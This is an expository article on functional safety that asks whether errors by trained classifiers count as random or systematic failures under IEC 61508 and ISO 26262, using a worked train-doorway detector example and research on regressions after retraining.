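# Whether machine learning misclassifications count as random or systematic failures

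## How safety standards separate random from systematic failures, and where a trained classifier fits

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with the protective functions of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too far or firing an airbag in a crash. Engineers in this field divide failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because of physical degradation or disturbance of a component, and engineers assign such failures a rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only changing the design, process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Engineers try to prevent systematic failures through disciplined development rather than assigning them a rate.

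Trained classifiers, the machine learning components that sort inputs such as camera images into classes, are hard to place in this scheme. A classifier can misclassify an input even when its hardware is sound and its code runs as intended. Some engineers count every misclassification as a systematic failure. Others assign it a probability, arguing that the inputs vary unpredictably even though the classifier is deterministic. A third group treats it as insufficient performance, a separate category in which nothing has broken. The choice affects what evidence a developer must give a certifier and whether that evidence can include a failure rate for the classifier.

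### What functional safety covers

The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for all industries and last revised in 2010. It defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, adopts this definition. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. For the tank, the hazardous event is a burst, the safety function is "close the inlet valve at 8 bar or above", and the safety-related system is the pressure sensor, controller and valve together.

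The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting, even if some risk remains.

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It covers both systematic failures and random hardware failures. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* quotes its definition of functional safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behavior". It is debatable whether a detector that makes an error when nothing is broken is malfunctioning, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such functional insufficiencies.

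### The two definitions

In IEC 61508, a random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more possible "degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A common example is a bit flip caused by radiation, where a particle strikes a memory cell and turns a stored 0 into a 1. No one can predict when this will happen, and an identical chip next to the affected one probably hasn't had the same bit flipped.

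The example may not strictly fit the wording. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objected that a bit changed by stray photons is physically random but hardly a case of degradation. The flipped bit does fit the ISO 26262 wording. According to eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, that standard defines a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution.

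A systematic failure, in IEC 61508, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate it. ISO 26262 defines it in essentially the same way. For example, if the programmer of the tank's controller writes "greater than 8" where the specification requires "8 or greater", the valve stays open whenever the reading is exactly 8 bar. Every copy of the program contains this fault from its first day and fails each time that reading comes up. Replacing the controller with a new one from the same production line does not remove the fault.

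Morgan also asked how documentation could eliminate a failure. One answer is that documentation errors cause some systematic failures. If a maintenance manual gives the wrong calibration value, correcting the manual ends the failures it was causing. eInfochips also lists systematic faults outside code, including a missing connection in a circuit schematic, an incorrect test procedure and a badly done safety analysis.

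### Why only random hardware failures receive a rate

The IEC explains its definition of random hardware failure in two notes, which a contributor signing as sw reproduced on a pilots' forum. Components degrade through several mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances make their failure times vary further. Equipment with many components therefore fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". For example, an engineer who counts the failures among a thousand relays over a year can use that count to estimate how many of the next thousand will fail in a year.

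According to the second note, no such estimate is possible for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. For example, how often the wrong line of code does damage depends on how often the pressure reads exactly 8 bar. A design team that doesn't know about the fault has no reason to count those occasions, and once it finds out, it will correct the line instead.

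*Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the functional safety consultancy exida, recounts that the standards committee originally thought of a systematic failure as one that a change in design or procedure could fix permanently. The members assumed that the fix would always be completely effective. Since a fixed failure would not happen again, they left systematic failures out of the calculation of future failures.

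This is a convention, and some practitioners depart from it. Hauge, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a reliability method called PDS that quantifies systematic failures as well, because its users want to predict as accurately as possible how equipment will perform in the field. The method separates failures that a test can reveal, such as a detector left in bypass after the previous test, from failures that normally appear only when a real demand arrives, such as a software error introduced by an update. PDS shows that an engineer can classify a failure as systematic without treating it as unquantifiable, although the method's existence doesn't show that its numbers are good.

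Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures and Probability*, asks why standards require measures against systematic failures if a probability already describes the system. Part of the answer is that textbooks define reliability as the probability that an item performs its function "under given conditions for a stated time interval". That probability is only as good as the description of those conditions, so it needs hazard analysis and specification alongside it.

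The forum contributor sw added a case that blurs the boundary. If a factory gets the composition of an alloy wrong, the fault is systematic because it comes from the process and affects the whole batch. Yet the parts still break at scattered times, in a pattern much like that of a good batch but shifted. A systematic fault can therefore produce failures that are random in time. The scatter in the alloy's failures still comes from the material, but software has no material to wear out, so any scatter in its failures has to come from what the program encounters in use.

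### Target numbers for functions and required rigour for software

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) explain that safety integrity consists of hardware safety integrity, which relates to random hardware failures, and systematic safety integrity, which relates to systematic failures. A function must meet the requirements for both.

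The numerical targets depend on how often the function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year (low demand), the target is an average probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails when a demand arrives at a random time. If it has to act more often, or continuously, the target is a frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
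|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The ceiling for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, amounts to one failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. The National Academies suggest the traffic lights at an intersection as an example of SIL 1, the lowest level, and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as an example of SIL 4, the highest.

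Suppose the tank's safety function needs SIL 2, so its pfd must stay below 10⁻². The sensor contributes 0.003, the controller's electronics 0.0001 and the valve 0.004. An engineer can add probabilities this small, and the sum of 0.0071 is within the SIL 2 band. The sum leaves out the program running on the controller because the calculation covers only random hardware failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows software faults under the systematic heading of IEC 61508.

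The SIL determines how carefully people have to develop the program. The standard prescribes techniques for specification, design, review and testing, and these become stricter as the level rises. Testers of a less critical program may only have to run every branch once, while testers of the most critical programs may have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Each element also has a grade for the quality of its development, called its systematic capability, and the lowest grade caps the SIL of the whole function. "SIL 2 software" therefore means software developed with the rigour that SIL 2 requires, not software that anyone has shown to fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred.

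ISO 26262 defines its own four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, and also treats random and systematic failures separately. For example, a developer may split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and give each a lower ASIL, but this does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures.

The arrangement reflects the history of the field. According to ISO/IEC, engineers concentrated on random hardware failures when safety functions existed only in hardware, then shifted their attention to mistakes in design and development as software took over more of the functions. A great deal is now known about how to avoid such mistakes in conventional programs. Much of that knowledge depends on someone first writing down what the program should do, but machine learning developers start far more from data than from a specification.

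### How a static classifier reaches an answer

A static model is a trained model whose parameters do not change in use. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "person" or "no person", and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as the algorithm can get them. They then freeze the parameters. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, limits its analysis to this kind of learning as a reasonable first step towards certification. ISO/IEC likewise envisage only static learning wherever the model can affect a safety function.

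In use, a frozen image classifier of the common neural-network type works as follows:

1. The image enters as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. The first layer multiplies these numbers by stored parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero.
3. Further layers do the same to the results of the layer before, each with its own stored parameters.
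4. The last layer yields one score for each class.
5. A fixed rule turns the scores into an answer, usually by picking the class with the highest score.

Every step is arithmetic on fixed parameters, so the same image always produces the same scores and the same answer, apart from some exceptions caused by how computers carry out the arithmetic. The classifier is a mathematical function, which Delseny and colleagues write as *h* with a subscript *θ* for the parameters. Two images are the same only if every pixel has the same value. Two photographs of one scene taken a second apart are different inputs, and the classifier may get one right and the other wrong.

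Delseny and colleagues also call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to conventional ones. This makes sense as a description of learning, because the training data are only a sample of what the model might meet, and a different sample would have produced different parameters. The white paper lists two other sources of error: the family of functions the developers chose may contain nothing close enough to the right one, and the training algorithm may settle on parameters that are not the best available. All of these act before the developers freeze the model, and after that the errors are fixed in its parameters.

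ISO/IEC sort AI components into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I components under existing safety standards, Class II components need additional methods, and no sufficient methods are yet known for Class III. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network can go into Class I like other software, but the deep learning model itself more likely belongs in Class II or III. The model can therefore misclassify an input even when all the code in the system has passed review.

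The next edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, is set to address these classes. The draft scope posted by the British standards body BSI includes Class II algorithms if developers also follow a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A note in the draft adds that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. The note covers a flipped bit in the processor that runs a classifier, but it does not settle whether a wrong answer from a working processor counts as a random or systematic failure.

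### A detector that is always wrong on the same 1,000 images

Suppose a driverless train photographs its doorway before each departure, and a static detector reports whether the doorway is clear. For simplicity, assume there are 1,000,000 possible images, all equally likely, and that every wrong answer counts as a failure. The detector is always wrong on the same 1,000 images and right on the other 999,000.

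Real image sets are far too large for such a list. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels that a camera could capture. The principle is the same, though. They define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over every image that it could possibly receive, with more weight, where needed, for the images more likely to occur. Those weights make up the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. Let *e* be 1 for an image that the detector gets wrong and 0 for one that it gets right, and let *w* be the probability of that image. The error rate is then

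*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ.

Each *w* in the example is one millionth and 1,000 of the *e*'s are 1, so the error rate is 0.001, or 0.1%.

Most of the errors are on backlit images, where the sun is behind the doorway. The million images include 10,000 of these, which account for 900 of the errors. The other 100 errors are among the remaining 990,000 images.

| Kind of image | Number of images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
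|---|---|---|---|
| Backlit | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
| All others | 990,000 | 100 | about 0.01% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The 0.1% error rate depends on both the detector and the operational profile. On a line where one image in ten is backlit, with the images otherwise unchanged, the same detector would err about 0.9% of the time.

If the line runs 1,000 departures a day, and each brings one image drawn at random from the million, the operator will see one wrong answer a day on average, or 365 a year. In most years the count will fall between about 330 and 400, but nobody can predict which departure will bring the next wrong answer. If every wrong answer were dangerous and no other safeguard stood behind the detector, one a day would be about 0.04 dangerous failures an hour, roughly 4,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling for a safety function. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that an error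 rate means little until it is compared with the target for the application, so a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is still unusable where the limit is once in 10⁹.

Whether that comparison is legitimate depends on what kind of failure a misclassification is, and the definitions support both answers. *Random Failure*, an entry in the oil industry's IADC Lexicon, includes a definition under which a random failure may depend on demands as well as time, so it can have a probability per demand instead of an hourly rate. Under the same definition, a systematic failure occurs with certainty once particular conditions hold. The detector fits both descriptions, because it fails with probability 1 when given one of the 1,000 wrong images and with probability 0.001 on a departure whose image nobody has seen yet. The set of wrong images is as fixed as the faulty line in the tank's controller,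 but a passenger on the platform sees failures at a steady frequency and at unpredictable moments, much as they would with a worn relay.

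## The case that every misclassification is a systematic failure

A trained classifier is software, and functional safety engineers treat software failures as systematic. The argument for treating misclassifications the same way is based on comparing them with each part of the IEC 61508 definition of systematic failure.

### The argument from the definition

The train's doorway detector, which is always wrong on the same 1,000 images, might report a clear doorway when someone is standing there.

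1. The error repeats. The detector will make it again whenever it receives the same image, and so will every copy of the detector on every other train.
2. The error has a cause in the way people built the detector. They may have collected too few backlit photographs, chosen a network that was too small or ended the training too soon.
3. Nothing has worn out. The detector's parameters are stored numbers, and the error occurs when every memory cell holds the number it should.
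4. Only a modification removes the error. Installing a fresh copy of the same detector changes nothing, whereas retraining it on more backlit photographs might help.

A misclassification that repeats and stems from a development decision meets the requirement that a systematic failure be "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Retraining changes the design, which is the kind of remedy given in the definition. The error is not a random hardware failure, because it involves no wear or other physical disturbance.

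Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that statistics work well for mechanical parts because engineers know how such parts fail, but that conventional software doesn't corrode or suffer fatigue. They also note that Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, who defend software failure rates, concede that a program that has failed once will fail again whenever exactly the same conditions return.

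The part about a cause is weaker than it looks. In the tank's controller, an engineer can name a reading of exactly 8 bar as the condition that produces the failure. Backlight isn't such a condition for the detector, which gets 9,100 of the 10,000 backlit images right. Only the full set of pixel values and parameters completely determines a wrong answer, and an engineer can't work out from this what to repair. A defender of the systematic view can answer that the definition doesn't require anyone to know the cause or be able to describe it briefly. A program can crash for years before anybody finds out why, and engineers don't call the crashes random in the meantime.

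### Support from safety engineers

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked whether learned components in cars fail in ways that programmed components don't. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to work out how each possible fault could lead to a harmful failure, so a new kind of failure might need a new kind of analysis. They found that faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning. Other faults only appear to be. If a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, for example, the fault lies in the conventional software that runs the network.

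These faults can only raise the component's error rate, where an error is "an incorrect output for some input". Most software failures take that form too, so Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing ISO 26262 recommendations on failure analysis apply to learned components. This supports the systematic view indirectly. If a misclassification looks like an ordinary software failure, a reader who accepts that software failures are systematic can conclude that misclassifications are too.

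Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that programmed software also has an error rate, because it has bugs, so having an error rate doesn't distinguish a classifier from a program. ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to reduce the risk from software failures to an acceptable level, and doesn't concentrate on measuring the error rate.

That rigour is harder to apply to a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the software methods in ISO 26262 would still be usable in two situations, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. In one, developers have a specification but can't interpret the component's inner workings. In the other, they can interpret the component but have no specification.

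| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, but component not interpretable | 26% | 97% |
| Component interpretable, but no specification | 50% | 52% |

Engineers building a neural network to recognise pedestrians usually can't fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or read the network's parameters as they would read code. Classifying the network's errors as systematic therefore means relying on a set of preventive methods, many of which don't work on it.

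The ISO/IEC technical report addresses this gap by extending the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI, and an annex works through the software part of IEC 61508 as an example. The report also identifies training data as a source of error, since a model is incorrect if its data leave out important cases. Adding more data doesn't always help, because too many common examples can make a model neglect rare but real situations. However, the report also discusses statistical evaluation, so it does not rule out quantitative evidence.

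The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, says in its guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that the quality and completeness of data sets could be a significant source of systematic failures. It recommends precautions such as keeping test data sufficiently independent of training data and checking whether the data cover the whole problem. The IET also doubts that developers can demonstrate the failure rates in current standards through testing alone, and expects them to need other arguments too.

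Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) mainly criticises ISO/IEC's description of an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. He argues that this description doesn't fit adaptive controllers, such as the neural network that NASA tested on a modified F-15 to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. For safety, he apparently requires an adaptive controller to be accurate on every input in its operational envelope. For a model that answers queries, engineers need to know which queries will arise and whether they can argue that the model is accurate on them.

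Requiring accuracy on all inputs leaves no obvious room for a tolerable error rate, so the requirement resembles the systematic view. But Ladkin leaves open how to turn it into a statement about risk, and says only that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. He reprints the IEC definition of systematic failure in an appendix without arguing that it covers misclassifications. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022), an earlier reply to Daniels and Tudor, defends statistical evaluation wherever the software and its use meet the necessary mathematical conditions. Ladkin therefore accepts that software fails deterministically and still allows engineers to estimate how often it will fail.

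### The worry about leaving known faults in place

One practical objection to failure rates is that they may allow a developer to leave a known and removable fault in the product. Suppose the train has a second safeguard, a pressure-sensitive door edge, and the certifier therefore allows the doorway detector one wrong answer in 500 departures. The detector passes with a rate of one in 1,000. Its developers know that 900 of its 1,000 wrong answers are on backlit images and that more backlit photographs would probably remove many of them, but the permitted rate gives them no reason to collect any. Passengers who board with the sun behind the doorway face an error rate of 9%, 45 times the permitted average.

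Daniels and Tudor describe similar pressure on conventional software. Companies want regulators to accept software not developed to a safety standard on the grounds that it has run long enough in service. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has all ten defects corrected. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more defects to appear in the corrected one.

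They also hold that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. This is statistically sound, but it discourages repairs, because a developer whose certificate depends on 10,000 hours of evidence may have to give up that evidence to fix a fault.

The worry is a good reason for certifiers to be careful about how they use rates, but it doesn't establish whether a misclassification is random or systematic. A certifier could require a rate below the target and also require developers to remove any known fault they reasonably can. Calling a failure systematic doesn't guarantee a repair either, since the ISO 26262 principle that Salay and Czarnecki describe allows some residual risk from software faults.

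Refusing to consider operating evidence has drawbacks too. Ladkin gives the example of a company whose industrial sensors have gone decades without a software-related failure. Its engineers wrote the software before the current IEC 61508 existed, so the standard nominally requires them to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety application. The rewritten software would have little operating history and might contain new bugs.

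### Whether retraining eliminates an error

The argument from the definition is weakest at the word "eliminated". The programmer of the tank's controller can find the faulty line, correct it and check which other parts of the program depend on it. After the correction, the controller will normally still handle the readings it handled correctly before.

A neural network rarely has an equivalent of a faulty line of code. Each score comes from a very large number of parameters acting together, and the same parameters produce the scores for other images. If an engineer changes a few of them to correct the answer for one image, the answers for others may change too. Developers can sometimes trace an error to bad training data, and Salay and colleagues mention a debugging technique for this. Even then, the usual repair is to correct the data and retrain the network.

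Retraining can replace the entire set of parameters. Salay and colleagues explain that the usual training methods can reach any of several solutions, which may differ greatly internally even if they behave similarly. A new training run may reach a different solution even with unchanged data. This makes it hard to debug errors and to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

An update to a classifier can cause negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens by comparing pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Two copies of a network called ResNet-152, which differed only in the random numbers from which training started, both reached 78.3% accuracy but gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. Assuming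 that half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. Even an update from AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, to ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of images.

Yan and colleagues then tried to reduce negative flips, the cases where the new model misclassifies an example that the old model classified correctly. During training, they penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with an extra penalty on examples that the old model had got right. When they retrained a smaller network this way, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while its overall error rate stayed at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. The only trivial way to get zero negative flips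 is to keep the old model, which leaves all of its errors in place.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues studied updates that add new classes in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). They trained an old model on half of the ImageNet classes and a new one on all of them, then compared the two on images from the original half. Their method slightly favours the old classes during training, so that the new classes don't displace them, and penalises departures from correct answers.

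| Update | Error rate before | Error rate after ordinary training | Negative flips after ordinary training | Negative flips after special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network retrained (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Same type of network, twice the classes (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% | 6.02% |
| Larger network, twice the classes (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% | 3.49% |

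The update to a larger network lowered the error rate by 3.23 percentage points, but that average hides new errors. The new model introduced errors on 6.14% of the images, so it must have corrected errors on 9.37%, which is about two new errors for every three removed.

Adding data to cover a gap, as the doorway team would do with backlit photographs, can have the same effect. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) notes that retraining a classifier on the old and new data together gives a better model but also a high rate of negative flips. An update can also do damage that an ordinary accuracy test misses. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) deals with models that still classify an input correctly after an update but are more easily fooled by altered versions of it.

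Recent language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Every model always chose its most probable next word fragment, so random word choice couldn't explain a changed answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, each update broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that the old version had solved. On MBPP, another programming test, each update broke between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks solved before. On a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, the older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

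Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. Low confidence in the old model's answers wasn't enough to identify them, and no single warning sign worked best across all tasks and updates. A developer who retrains a model therefore can't safely retest only the cases that looked fragile before. *RAGFlip* (2026) extends the study of negative flips to search components, where replacing one retrieval model with another can improve the average result and still worsen the results for individual queries.

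These experiments have two limits as evidence about safety functions. They measure broad updates, such as a new network or a new version, rather than repairs aimed at one known fault, so they are better evidence of side effects than of whether a targeted repair succeeds. The image classifiers also misclassified between a fifth and a third of all images. A detector with a much lower error rate will have far fewer negative flips, because every negative flip is an error by the new model.

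The share of errors that are new could still matter. In the three updates in the table, between a fifth and a third of the errors after ordinary training were on images that the old model had classified correctly. If retraining reduced the doorway detector's wrong answers from 1,000 to 400, a similar share would mean that about 100 of the 400 were new. The railway would have a better detector, but it would miss some passengers whom the old one had reliably detected.

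### Why a difficult repair does not make a fault random

The definition of a systematic failure specifies what kind of action can eliminate it, but doesn't require that action to be easy or free of side effects. Each of the 100 new errors in the retrained detector would recur whenever its image recurred, and persist until somebody changed the design again. Retraining would have replaced one set of systematic faults with a smaller, partly overlapping set.

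Updates to conventional software also break things that used to work, though to a lesser degree. Researchers borrowed the word "regression" for these losses from the software industry. Programmers can often confine the effects of a change to one part of the code, but developers of a neural network usually can't. That makes a network's faults harder to remove, and the whole model needs testing again after each repair. The IET likewise advises that when developers retrain a model because its input data have drifted, they should repeat the verification and update the safety argument before returning the model to service.

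The definition also allows remedies outside the network, since it mentions operational procedures and "other relevant factors". The railway could fit a hood over the camera or have staff check the doorway when the sun is low. Either measure might end the failures on backlit images without changing the network's parameters. Salay and colleagues think better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for the most critical car functions. They want the standard to require fault tolerance as well, such as a second pedestrian recogniser with a different model and training set, whose disagreement with the first would serve as a warning. The second recogniser can stop some of the first one's errors from causing harm, though the errors still occur.

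The objection is stronger when it concerns all of a classifier's errors together. A developer can always eliminate one wrong answer by adding a rule for that exact image, although the camera will hardly ever produce the same pixels again. Eliminating every error is harder, and none of the special training methods that Yan and Ricci and their colleagues tested eliminated even the negative flips. According to exida, the standards committee left systematic failures out of its calculations because it assumed that repairs would always work, which isn't true of retraining. A misclassification can still meet the definition of a systematic failure, but the committee's reason for giving such failures no rate doesn't apply to it.

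## The case for giving misclassifications a failure rate

Engineers who want to give misclassifications a failure rate rely on two claims, often without distinguishing them. The strong claim is that a trained model is random by nature, so some of its errors are random failures. The weak claim is that the errors are systematic but occur at unpredictable times, because nobody knows which inputs the model will receive next. Engineers who accept only the weak claim can still give the model a failure probability. This treats a deterministic component as quasi-random, since the probability describes the inputs rather than the component.

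If the strong claim is true, standards that define all software faults as systematic are wrong about classifiers. If only the weak claim is true, those definitions can stay, and the remaining question is whether to assign a rate to systematic failures.

### The claim that learned models are random by nature

In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues make the strong claim that machine learning models are "stochastic by nature and therefore affected by random errors". ISO 26262 deals with both random and systematic errors in hardware but only with systematic ones in software, so they argue that the software standards in their current form don't apply to these models. Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) take the same position in *VEDLIoT*, a paper about a European project on energy-efficient deep learning for connected devices. They argue that the "probabilistic nature" of deep learning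 has overturned the assumption that software contains only systematic faults.

Delseny and colleagues support the claim with two kinds of error from learning theory. Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance is error from sensitivity to small changes in the training data. If the supplier trained the doorway detector ten times, each time on a different sample of photographs, one version might be wrong on 900 images and another on 1,150. This spread is variance, and it is random, but the railway installs only one version, whose errors are already fixed.

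The white paper describes random errors as the different values someone gets by repeating the same measurement, and a systematic error as one that produces the same value every time. A frozen detector's errors repeat, so the paper's own definitions also make them systematic.

If the detector erred at random on one run in 1,000, running it three times on every photograph and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about three in a million. But a frozen detector gives the same answer on all three runs, so its error rate stays at one in 1,000.

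Kaiser and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a network will perform as intended, because its behaviour depends on the data used for training and validation. That is true, but developers can't give an absolute guarantee for most conventional programs either. An error that comes from the training data also originates in development, like other systematic failures. Kaiser and colleagues also use the terms loosely, counting hardware faults that arise while the model is running among the "systematic faults".

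The word "probabilistic" may also come partly from the form of a network's output. Many classifiers convert their scores into numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities, so the detector might output 0.97 for "clear" and 0.03 for "blocked". The same image always produces the same numbers, and they aren't reliable probabilities of failure. Delseny and colleagues warn that it is usually wrong to read them as the classifier's confidence unless developers take particular care, for example by calibrating them against observed results.

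Some models draw random numbers while they run. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which defines reliability for deterministic programs, covers these models by treating the random seed, the number that starts the sequence, as another input. The program is then deterministic, and the randomness comes from its inputs.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes the two claims. Pai calls a static model deterministic and its responses "systematic in being correct or incorrect", but still gives the model a probability of failure because the inputs arrive with certain frequencies and some of them produce wrong answers. This is the weak claim, which doesn't require randomness inside the model.

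### Why deterministic programs fail at unpredictable times

The weak claim is much older than deep learning. Researchers published the first software reliability model in 1967, and a year later the subject came up at a NATO conference on software engineering. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) recounts that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told the conference that nobody can establish a program's quality after it is written, because that quality depends so much on how people designed it. Two other participants, Llewelyn and Wickens, wanted customers to be able to measure a program's performance by experiment, running more experiments when they needed more confidence. Safety engineers still disagree about whether to rely on disciplined development or on measurement.

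Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, showed how to do the measuring. They divide a program's operation into runs, each of which turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs. Any nontrivial program has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and changing a single bit may make a working input fail. They therefore treat the exact inputs as if they were selected at random, according to what they call the operational profile.

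If neither the program nor its profile changes, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the time the program runs. Musa and Ackerman model the failures as a Poisson process, which statisticians also use for telephone calls reaching a switchboard. Each caller has a reason for ringing at that moment, but the operator doesn't know those reasons, so sees calls arriving at random times and at a steady average rate.

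Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual distinction between random and systematic failures very misleading. "Systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure, which happens the same way every time. But users care about when a system fails in operation, and that depends on when an input that triggers a fault next arrives. Since nobody can predict this, Littlewood concludes that engineers need probabilities for systematic failures too.

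A year later Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the argument as a model, using the protection system of a nuclear reactor as their example:

1. Collect every demand that the reactor could ever make on the system. Each demand is a whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates.
2. Mark the demands that the program handles wrongly. These form the failure set, which stays fixed as long as nobody changes the program.
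3. Give each demand the probability with which it occurs in use.
4. Whenever the reactor makes a demand, it may or may not fall in the failure set, so the program's failures form a random process even though the set is fixed.

They conclude that systematic failures are just as random as hardware failures, although the uncertainty comes from a completely different source.

A critic might reply that such a probability only reflects ignorance, and would disappear if engineers understood the program fully. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, answers this by distinguishing an assessor's uncertainty about which inputs cause failures from uncertainty about which inputs will arrive. Suppose an engineer had the complete list of the 1,000 images that the doorway detector gets wrong. The engineer would then know everything relevant about the detector,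 but there would still be a failure probability, of exactly 0.001, because the engineer couldn't say which image the next departure would bring.

The model also explains why the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Littlewood and colleagues treat a fault as the set of demands on which repairing it would prevent failure, so the repair lowers the pfd by the total probability of those demands. In a study of IBM software that both Littlewood and Zhao cite, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For the detector, a repair that corrected all 900 errors on backlit images and introduced no new ones would cut the pfd from 0.001 to 0.0001, but correcting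 900 errors on images that the train never encounters would not change it.

### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

The formula for the pfd follows from elementary probability. Let *w*(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. The chance that the next input produces a failure is the sum, over every possible input, of

*w*(*x*) × (probability of failure if the input is *x*).

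For a component that fails at random, such as a worn relay, the factor in brackets could be any number from 0 to 1. A static classifier always gives the same answer to *x*, so the factor is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Writing *e*(*x*) for this 1 or 0 gives

pfd = Σ *w*(*x*) *e*(*x*),

where Σ means "add up over all inputs". The classifier determines every *e* and the operational profile determines every *w*. This is the same weighted sum that gave the doorway detector's error rate, so its pfd is also 0.001. The classifier's determinism is therefore part of the calculation and not an objection to it.

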